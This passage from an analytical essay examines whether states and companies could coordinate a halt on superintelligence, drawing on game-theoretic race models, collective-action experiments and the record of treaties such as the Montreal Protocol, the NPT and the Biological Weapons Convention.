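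The last row is relevant to Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader could use its lead to work on safety. A leader that is 0.2 ahead wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, it is still more likely than not to win, but its chance falls to 62%. The United States may not have a lead that large, given that the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind in December 2026.

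The thresholds are less precise than they look, partly because they depend on the assumption that pausing removes all risk. If a state that paused and then won still had a 5% chance of catastrophe, the thresholds for equal rivals would move from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.0 and 6.3.

A bigger problem is that even when both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, just slowly and safely. That is closer to pacing than to a moratorium. The zero on this scale is defeat by a rival that keeps control of its AI, so a government that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction has a very low C and will race. In the LessWrong test, holding back means that nobody builds anything, so the fear of losing does not appear in the formula. A state that fears its rival above all may therefore find a full halt easier to accept than a slower race, provided it believes the halt is real.

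### Does it help to pause alone?

The model by Abraham and colleagues, who work at the research organisation RAND, is simpler. It concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work, which would probably come before superintelligence. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps a steady pace against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

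(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma when c is the larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the dividing line is c = 2.4.

In this model, restraint is never a country's best response to a rival that is racing, however bad a catastrophe would be. The rival's acceleration has already created the danger, so slowing down only lowers the country's own chance of coming first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint can be the best response if a catastrophe would be bad enough, because one state's pause makes everyone a little safer. When one of two equal rivals pauses, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. In both models, a country has little reason to pause alone against a close rival.

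### What if the race takes years?

In the model so far, each side chooses once. Real governments can revise their plans, and repeated play often makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other later. But reaching the goal ends the game, so the other side can't punish the move that reaches it.

Abraham and colleagues handle this by giving each round a probability p that nobody gets there. Let G be the net gain from accelerating against a steady rival in a single round, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and let d be how much more a country earns in the meantime from steady work than from accelerating. If each country picks one policy and sticks to it, restraint is stable when

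G × (1 − p)/p < d

Suppose c = 1 in the earlier example, so that G = 1.4. Then d has to be more than about 0.16 if the chance of arrival is 10% a round, and more than 1.4 if it is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as the goal comes closer, which is worrying if forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right. And d may not be positive, since companies that release better models sooner usually earn more.

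The threat of retaliation can make it in a rival's interest to hold back. This works if each country would answer a breach by accelerating permanently, superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and both countries do better when both hold back than when both accelerate. The last condition is plausible because racing is expensive. But each side has to notice a breach in time to respond.

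In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

### How sure must each side be?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premises and reject his conclusion. If superintelligence really would let one state overpower all others, they argue, then racing to it brings three dangers:

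- Rivals might attack before the project succeeds. If they can spy on it they may simply keep up, but then the lead disappears.
- To outrun every other army and AI system, the technology would have to improve extremely fast, and that is when people are most likely to lose control of it.
- Whoever controlled the system would have the same power over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory could still end American democracy.

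Rendall and colleagues conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Of the three dangers, war seems the least certain. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, though they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

In a trust dilemma, a state should hold back only if it is sure enough that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman argue that this takes much less than certainty, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race, so inspections could be far from perfect. But a state that fears domination loses more if inspectors wrongly report that its rival is holding back. With the payoffs from the LessWrong test (V = 1, D = 9 and a 15% chance of disaster), racing against a rival that holds back lowers a state's payoff by 0.5. If losing is only as bad as winning is good,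 holding back against a racer lowers its payoff by 0.85, so it should hold back when it is at least 0.85/(0.85 + 0.5) = 63% sure that its rival will. If losing is as bad as a disaster, holding back against a racer lowers its payoff by 4.25, and it has to be 89% sure.

Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states think being dominated by a rival is as bad as extinction. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States therefore builds it, despite the risk to humanity. So Aschenbrenner is right that fear of being left behind makes agreements fragile, even where it doesn't make them impossible, and good inspection is most important for the states with the greatest fear of each other.

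A mistaken belief can also start a race. Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and companies linked to the United States constructed almost all of the story of China racing. Alibaba's roadmap is some evidence that China is racing, though one company's plan is not a national policy. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing, their best response is to race, and China's best response is then to race too.

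### Who does the choosing?

The models by Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. each have two players. This simplification is reasonable to the extent that the US and Chinese governments can control the companies on their territory. Roussel et al. expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, much as extra teams usually increase the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Both models also assume that everyone agrees on the cost of a catastrophe, C. Suppose instead that two equal rivals both face the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9, but one puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The first would hold back if the second did, but the second will race regardless, so the first races too. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore achieves little.

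Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from the West, and it shows concern more than willingness to give up an advantage. President Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

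Finally, states don't choose as one person would. Roussel and colleagues note that the ruling party in the United States is also competing to keep the presidency at the next election, which favours short-term decisions. The few people who would control a superintelligence could also gain enormous power, while most of their fellow citizens might gain little or lose their say in government. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that superintelligence might save an individual leader from dying of old age. Someone who expects that much from winning has a larger V, and by the formula V/(V + D) will accept a greater chance of disaster than the country as a whole should. A halt could therefore be in a country's interest without appealing to the people who have to agree to it.

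## Why does agreement get harder as the number of actors grows?

Each extra actor is one more that might break an agreement, which gives the others less reason to keep it. A large group may still succeed at tasks where members can make up for one that fails. But if a single failure ruins the result, a group of a few hundred will probably fail even when each member is very reliable.

### Smaller shares

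The economist Mancur Olson argued in his classic *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a share of the benefit. In a small group, one member may benefit enough to make doing the whole job alone worthwhile, and members notice who is shirking. Members of a large group contribute little unless someone compels them or offers a reward that only contributors get.

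The incentive to defect grows with numbers, as Dasdan explains, if the gain from defecting and the total harm it causes both stay fixed. Let g be the gain, H the expected harm and N the number of actors, who share the harm equally. Defecting pays when

g > H/N

In the earlier example of a hasty release, g was $10 billion and H was $100 billion. Five equal actors would each bear $20 billion of the harm, so each would hold back. Twenty would each bear $5 billion, so each would go ahead.

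Extinction is again an exception, because each actor would lose everything no matter how many actors there were. In that case, having more actors makes agreement harder mainly because each one has to trust more of the others to hold back.

### Sum, best effort or weakest link

Olson's argument fits tasks where contributions add up, such as cutting carbon emissions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many tasks don't work this way. Only the greatest effort counts in a best-shot task, as when one laboratory finds a cure for everyone, while only the smallest counts in a weakest-link task. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, repeat his example of a round island protected by a dike, where the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is.

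Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less. An islander who neglects one stretch of the dike gets flooded too, so he gains nothing by leaving the work to others. With a best-shot good such as a cure, everyone may wait for somebody else to pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this order in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

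Preventing superintelligence is close to a weakest-link problem among those able to build it, because prevention fails if any one of them succeeds. But cooperation is harder than it is with the dike, because a developer that breaks a moratorium may expect to gain enormously, while no islander gets rich by lowering the dike.

Some kinds of defence depend most on the weakest effort, and others on the strongest. Arce and Sandler class protection against computer viruses as a "weaker-link" good, meaning that the least careful user matters most but extra care by others still helps. They class vaccines as a "better-shot" good, where the greatest effort matters most but the runner-up adds something, as the second polio vaccine did. They also put checking treaty compliance and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in this class, which suggests that a few capable governments could do much of this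 work for everyone. Enforcing a treaty, however, for instance by stopping smugglers, is a weaker-link task.

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is at first a best-shot problem, since one team could find a method that everyone can use. Having more teams therefore helps. If each team had an independent 5% chance of success, ten teams would have a 40% chance that at least one succeeded, and a hundred teams would have a 99% chance. Frontier developers also have their own reasons to fund the research, because they need products that follow instructions. But putting a method into use is a weakest-link problem, because every developer of dangerous systems has to adopt it, even if it is slow or expensive.

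### What 99% compliance comes to

Suppose a halt fails if any one of N actors breaks it, and each actor independently complies with probability p. The chance that all comply is p^N. The second column of the table gives this chance for p = 0.99, an illustrative value. The third gives the p needed for a 90% chance that all comply.

| Actors | Chance that all comply, if independent | Reliability needed for 90% | Chance that all comply, if linked |
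|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 98.95% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 99.89% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 99.989% | 0.33 |

Full compliance becomes less likely with more years, just as it does with more actors. If each actor has a 99% chance of complying in any given year, ten actors have only a 37% chance of all complying for ten years.

The calculation underestimates the chance of success in several ways. For example, it assumes all actors are equally able to do harm. If only ten of a thousand could build superintelligence, the chance of success would be 0.90, whatever the other 990 did. But the number who could build it will probably rise as training gets cheaper.

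The calculation also assumes that actors decide independently, but they watch each other and respond to the same events. The last column shows how much this can matter. It assumes a 90% chance of good conditions, say because inspections work and the public is alarmed, in which each actor complies with probability 0.999, and a 10% chance of bad conditions, in which each complies with probability 0.909. The average is still 0.99, but the chance that all of a hundred actors comply rises to 81%. However, defections also cluster. In bad conditions, several of the hundred actors would almost certainly defect, and each defection would give the others a reason to follow.

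Finally, the calculation counts any breach as total failure. A defector with few chips might need years to build anything dangerous, which would give the others time to notice and stop it, or at least to do more safety research. So unless the defector is already close to superintelligence, a halt is more like a weaker-link good, where one actor's failure reduces everyone's protection but doesn't eliminate it.

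### Honest mistakes

Having more actors causes trouble even if all of them want what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that it resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

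The mathematics is the compliance sum again. Suppose an action would do harm, and each of N actors has an independent chance p of mistakenly thinking it would do good. The chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors in actors' estimates follow a normal distribution. If the action's net harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each actor has a 16% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50% with four actors, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. If the harm equals three standard deviations, the chance is below 3% even with twenty. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst when the evidence is unclear, as it is on whether a new kind of AI would be safe. Of ten developers who all care about safety, the first to go ahead will tend to be the one that most overrates its own precautions. The model leaves out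 the hope of profit, which may push all ten estimates upwards.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when everyone has to consent, because the most pessimistic member can block a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the UN Security Council. An AI treaty that needs every country's signature could therefore fail either at the start, because one government underrates the treaty, or later, because another underrates the danger.

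They suggest that actors first share their evidence and reasoning. If that isn't possible, or doesn't settle the matter, each can ask what it would conclude if it turned out to be the most optimistic of all. In their example, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by obeying a law or holding a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules. National laws don't settle disputes between nations, though, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

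The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much progress has come from people who defied the majority, and that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss one such case, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that defiance may have done good because past societies were too conformist. For superintelligence, it matters more that nobody could undo a mistake. But defiance can also protect an agreement, for example if an engineer exposes a secret project.

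### What happens in the laboratory

The clearest evidence on weakest-link problems comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put students at Texas A&M University in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and earned in dollars

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

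Each student earned $1.30 if all chose effort level 7 and $0.70 if all chose level 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing less than the rest, so selfishness did not stop them from all choosing 7. Yet by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1, as Crawford reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). When the same students played in fixed pairs, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. They evidently understood the game, because when effort was free, 96% of them chose 7 by the fifth round.

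The difference arises partly because each actor has to be surer of every other actor as the group grows. For a student choosing between 7 and 1, 7 pays better only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above a half. In a pair, the student has to be more than 50% sure of one partner. In a group of 16, the student has to be more than 95% sure of each of the other fifteen. Similarly, in one example from the two-player race, a state has to be 63% sure of its rival before it holds back. With nine rivals, it would have to be 95% sure of each, and with 99 rivals, 99.5% sure of each.

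Keeping the same partner also mattered, since effort showed no clear trend when pairs changed every round. The United States and China, or the few leading developers, are more like fixed pairs, which is a reason to begin with them.

Most experiments on avoiding a catastrophe let contributions add up. Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised the standard game in 2008, and *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews the results. Six players get €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose it all with a known probability. No group reached the target when that probability was 10%, one in ten did at 50%, and half did at 90%.

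A player who gives a fair share keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps, on average, €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. The groups that faced a low risk had no good reason to pay. The groups that faced a 90% risk had a good reason, but half of them still failed. Believing in the danger seems necessary for cooperation, but it isn't enough.

Groups with unequal wealth do better when the rich lead. In a 2011 version by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, only 20% of these groups succeeded, but 60% did when players could announce non-binding pledges. The rich players used their pledges to show early on that they would pay more, and the poor players trusted them. In another experiment, an intermediate target raised the success rate of poor groups from zero to a third. But the rich helped only when they were in danger too. In a 2013 experiment by Maxwell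 Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 88% of groups succeeded when everyone had the same wealth and faced the same risk, compared with 13% when the poor faced more risk than the rich. Cooperation on AI could be similarly difficult if the countries and companies with the most chips also feel the safest.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In these games, players know how much they must contribute together to avoid disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg withheld that information from some groups of ten. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always avoided disaster, even when they didn't know how bad it would be, but cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know the threshold.

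Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty in a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. A group of ten had to buy enough chips to reach a threshold, or each player would lose €15. The first hundred chips were cheap and the rest cost €1 each.

| Threshold | Approximate value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
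|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The middle column is the €15 loss divided by the width of the range in chips, plus the five cents that the game paid each player for every chip. When the range is 20 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points, so the chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs.

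A warning can help if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played Milinski's game in groups of six. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups contributed enough. When it could be anywhere between $0 and $240, only 30% of groups reached $120. If players learned halfway through that the threshold was within 10% of $120, 70% of groups reached that amount, but if they learned only that it was within 30%, 40% did. Each condition had only ten groups, so the rise from 30% to 70% could be chance.

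Nobody can say to within 10% how capable an AI has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI safety has the same weakness as these games, made worse because actors can't see how others would respond to a warning. It proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans in advance for what they would do if certain things happened. This could make them more sure of how the others would act, though it wouldn't show where the danger starts. A treaty can also set its own limit, such as a cap on training compute. Inspectors would then know what to check, but a member who thought the real danger lay far beyond the limit would still be tempted to exceed it.

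### Group size and talking

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) tested group size and communication together, with 351 students in Kunming, China. The game was like Milinski's, with a 50% chance of losing everything if the group missed its target. In some groups, players could answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to succeed.

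| Players in a group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 50% | about 90% |
| 7 | about 30% | about 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Even this crude communication helped, mostly by keeping players from giving up when their group fell behind. In absolute terms, it helped the largest groups least, but each condition had only eight groups of eleven players, so the difference between 10% and 20% is about one group.

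Players in large groups did not give significantly less per person than players in small ones, so part of the effect of group size may be statistical. If people give slightly too little on average, a group of three will sometimes reach the target because it happens to have generous members. A larger group is less likely to do so because its average will usually be closer to the overall average.

Generous players rescued some groups by giving €4, double their share, which made up for players who gave nothing. Actors can compensate for each other in this way when they build defences or pay for inspections, but not in a moratorium, because a developer that has already stopped can't make up for one that hasn't. The minimum-effort game is the better guide to a moratorium, and large groups do much worse in it.

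Smaller groups could also act without waiting for everyone. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) compared this approach, named after the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, with relying on global cooperation alone, and Ostrom's did better in the experiments.

### From students to states

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. A student in Texas could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in two hours. A government that feared for its country's survival would think harder and take more advice. But the Texas students already understood their game and still couldn't rely on fifteen strangers. Higher stakes would not remove that problem, and might make trusting the others feel riskier.

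Governments and companies can inspect each other, sign binding contracts, punish breaches and negotiate for months, none of which the students could do. The experiments therefore show how groups behave without institutions, and real actors should do better in that respect. But their task is harder in other ways. Each student decided alone, which no government does, and no student had to keep an agreement for decades or could use a victory to dominate the others for good. The students also knew the rules and usually the chance of disaster, while governments disagree about whether there is any danger at all.

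The number of players in these games, at least, is realistic, since six to sixteen is about the number of organisations near the frontier today. But none of the games can show what hundreds of actors would do.

The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the success rates. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment in northern China and again with people from 33 countries, and got nearly the same results. We can therefore reasonably expect that eleven companies would find it harder to agree than three and that talking would help them, but the results don't show that eleven companies would have a 20% chance of success.

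## What does the record of past agreements show?

Most treaties outside trade and finance have had no measurable effect. The agreements that worked mostly covered things that were easy to give up, or imposed heavy penalties for breaking the rules. Superintelligence would be hard to give up, but a country that secretly built it might be among the victims of the resulting catastrophe, which was rarely true of countries that cheated on earlier agreements.

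### Do treaties work?

The broadest evidence is a 2022 review led by the international lawyer Steven Hoffman. His team went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and pooled the 82 that gave enough detail. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm. For example, the review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

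Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Poirier defines it in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference, which is a bad sign for any AI agreement that would only require companies to publish safety reports. Physical inspections might do better, since oversight in many treaties is little more than a committee reading governments' reports on themselves.

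Large negotiating forums also tended to produce weaker treaties, possibly because each additional country wants something removed from the text. Poirier says agreements among fewer than about five countries seemed to be more effective. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, studies that measured from signing found much larger effects than studies that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none. Attention during the negotiations may have more effect than the law that follows, which is worrying for a halt meant to last decades.

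The review has limits. Some of the treaties may work but lack good studies. Countries also choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members in ways that are hard to correct for. Most importantly for AI, the review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the deals between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedent for one between Washington and Beijing. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for instance, the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

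Later work on environmental treaties reaches a conclusion similar to that of Hoffman's team. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a comment in *Nature* by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who see many meetings and decisions but very little effect on the world.

### Five cases

An average over dozens of treaties says little about why some work. The table compares four attempts at restraint and one huge repair job.

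| Case | Actors who mattered | Cost of complying | Detecting a breach | Substitutes | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Few producers, many users | Low | Reliable but slow | Good ones within years | Trade bans |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Dozens of states | High for some | Fairly good | An ally's protection | Sanctions, sometimes war |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Any state with modern laboratories | Low for most | Very poor | Other weapons | Almost none |
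| Heritable gene editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low | Poor | Embryo screening | Prison in some countries |
| Year-2000 repairs | Millions of organisations | High, but the payer benefited | Owners could test their own systems | Replacing the system | The owner's computers fail |

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has joined, and *Lessons for COP30* puts the reduction in these chemicals at 98%. But this was an easy problem to solve. The largest producer, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of over $1 trillion even if no other country joined, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.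 Other countries had more reason to hesitate, but members banned trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to switch.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. The delay of about six years before the rise was reported did little lasting damage to the ozone layer, but six years might be enough for a developer who broke a halt on superintelligence to build it.

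The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a harder task. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in keeping the number low. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu also found in 2016 that countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after ratifying it, so the average result for security treaties hides at least one probable success. American protection also gave allies a substitute for their own bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Enforcing the treaty took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Even so, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty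 in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been much better at stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons than at getting the nuclear powers to give theirs up. It let five countries keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to work towards disarmament. World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mainly because of decisions in Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that the world's nuclear arsenals grew during 2025. A moratorium on superintelligence would need the leading developers to stop too, so the NPT's success in limiting the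 spread of weapons is only partly relevant.

The NPT's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Diplomats from 130 states needed a consensus, but Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a handful of states, including Iran and the United States, could not settle their disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to the war in Iran and the nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. The treaty remains in force, which shows that a few members can block new commitments without ending existing ones.

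The clearest warning is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, once the programme's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this.

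### What happens without a treaty?

Scientists can sometimes hold back without a treaty. At an international summit in 2015, leading researchers agreed that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly accepted it. Many countries had already banned the practice. In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none had warned the public.

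He Jiankui had expected praise, but his colleagues condemned him and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, his government called it premature, and he did not go ahead. Restraint therefore held after the first breach and may even have grown stronger. But the breach harmed or endangered only three children, brought He Jiankui neither money nor power, and came when there was little commercial pressure. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely, so restraint may be harder to maintain in the future.

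The year-2000 repairs needed even less agreement. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, and many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies, hospitals and governments worldwide checked and repaired their own systems, at a total cost of at least $300 billion by most estimates. Very little broke when the date arrived. Some of the money was probably wasted, since countries that did far less, such as Italy and Russia, had few failures too. But those countries may have depended less on computers, or benefited from corrected software made elsewhere.

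The Y2K repairs are a good precedent for resilience, because each owner paid mainly to protect itself, and governments only had to coordinate and share information. However, everyone knew the exact date of the danger and could test for it by setting a clock forward. Neither is true of superintelligence, and experiments with uncertain thresholds suggest that such uncertainty makes a large difference.

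Published software has proved hard to restrict. The American government treated strong encryption much like a weapon, limited its export, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed most of the restrictions, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount. The case is a close parallel to controlling open-weight models but a poor one to controlling frontier training, which needs a large number of chips.

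### How does AI compare with weapons?

In a paper he revised in November 2026, Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions. He uses "AI" to mean systems near or above human-level general intelligence. The ratings are his own judgments.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Small | Small | Almost complete |
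| Separating civil from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Inspectors can track materials | Hard, but large computing sites are partly visible |
| Damage to reputation | High | Mixed | Low, because leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
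| Time available for a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

Dasdan concludes that AI does worse on most dimensions. It is plausible that AI does worse, but counting dimensions exaggerates the difference, because the first three rows largely repeat the fact that the same AI is useful to armies and to businesses. He himself considers this the most important barrier.

The rating for substitutes also depends on what an agreement would ban. A ban on AI in general would leave no substitute, but if only superintelligence were banned, countries could keep the AI they already have, and weaker systems could provide many of the same benefits. The need to separate civil from military use also depends on what is banned. If an agreement stopped every large training run, nobody would need to know what each run was for. The difficulty would be choosing the limit, because a model that is better at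 ordinary programming is usually also better at AI research.

Reputations can change. Treaties already restricted poison gas when armies on both sides used it in the First World War, and revulsion at the results helped bring about a wider ban in 1925. He Jiankui misjudged how his peers would react. An accident could change the current low rating for AI, though perhaps too late.

Dasdan's choice of cases makes past coordination look easier than it was. He counts all three kinds of weapons as examples of substantial, though imperfect, coordination. If he had counted biological weapons as a failure because of the Soviet programme, AI would look less exceptional and arms control less reliable. His table also has no row for the harm that cheats would do to themselves, although he argues elsewhere in the paper that losing control of AI would hurt the winner too.

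Dasdan also offers the war in Ukraine as an example of competitive pressure. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasters expected it to make over 4.5 million in 2025. He acknowledges that no agreement limited drones, so the war can't show whether one would have held. Governments didn't agree to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons until November 2026.

### Would it be harder than the Cold War treaties?

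An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) attributes the comparison to a Mr Enriquez, who reasons that companies as well as states would have to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic called for AI arms control in June 2026 but warned that it would be much more challenging than for other technologies. A commentary from the National University of Singapore says that governments seem less willing to accept the burdens of verification than they were with nuclear weapons.

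The number of companies may matter less than Enriquez suggests, because governments can give companies orders. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so those two governments could make the agreement and then impose it on their own companies. The companies' influence over those governments is a bigger problem. The forum post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* points out that nobody was selling nuclear weapons to the public during the Cold War. No industry therefore stood to lose its main product.

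The same post argues that countries signed nuclear treaties after seeing what the bomb could do, but would have to agree to a pause before seeing superintelligence. This is a serious obstacle, but governments have occasionally banned weapons in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. In both cases, though, armed forces had little need for the weapons they gave up.

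### How much can the record tell us?

The famous treaties are a biased sample, because people remember successes like the Montreal Protocol more readily than failed proposals. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control over dangerous nuclear work. The United States wanted to keep its own bombs until inspections were running, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Anyone drafting a halt on superintelligence faces the same dispute over whether inspections must be running before the leader gives up its advantage, and AI proposals that copy the inspections of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do not avoid it.

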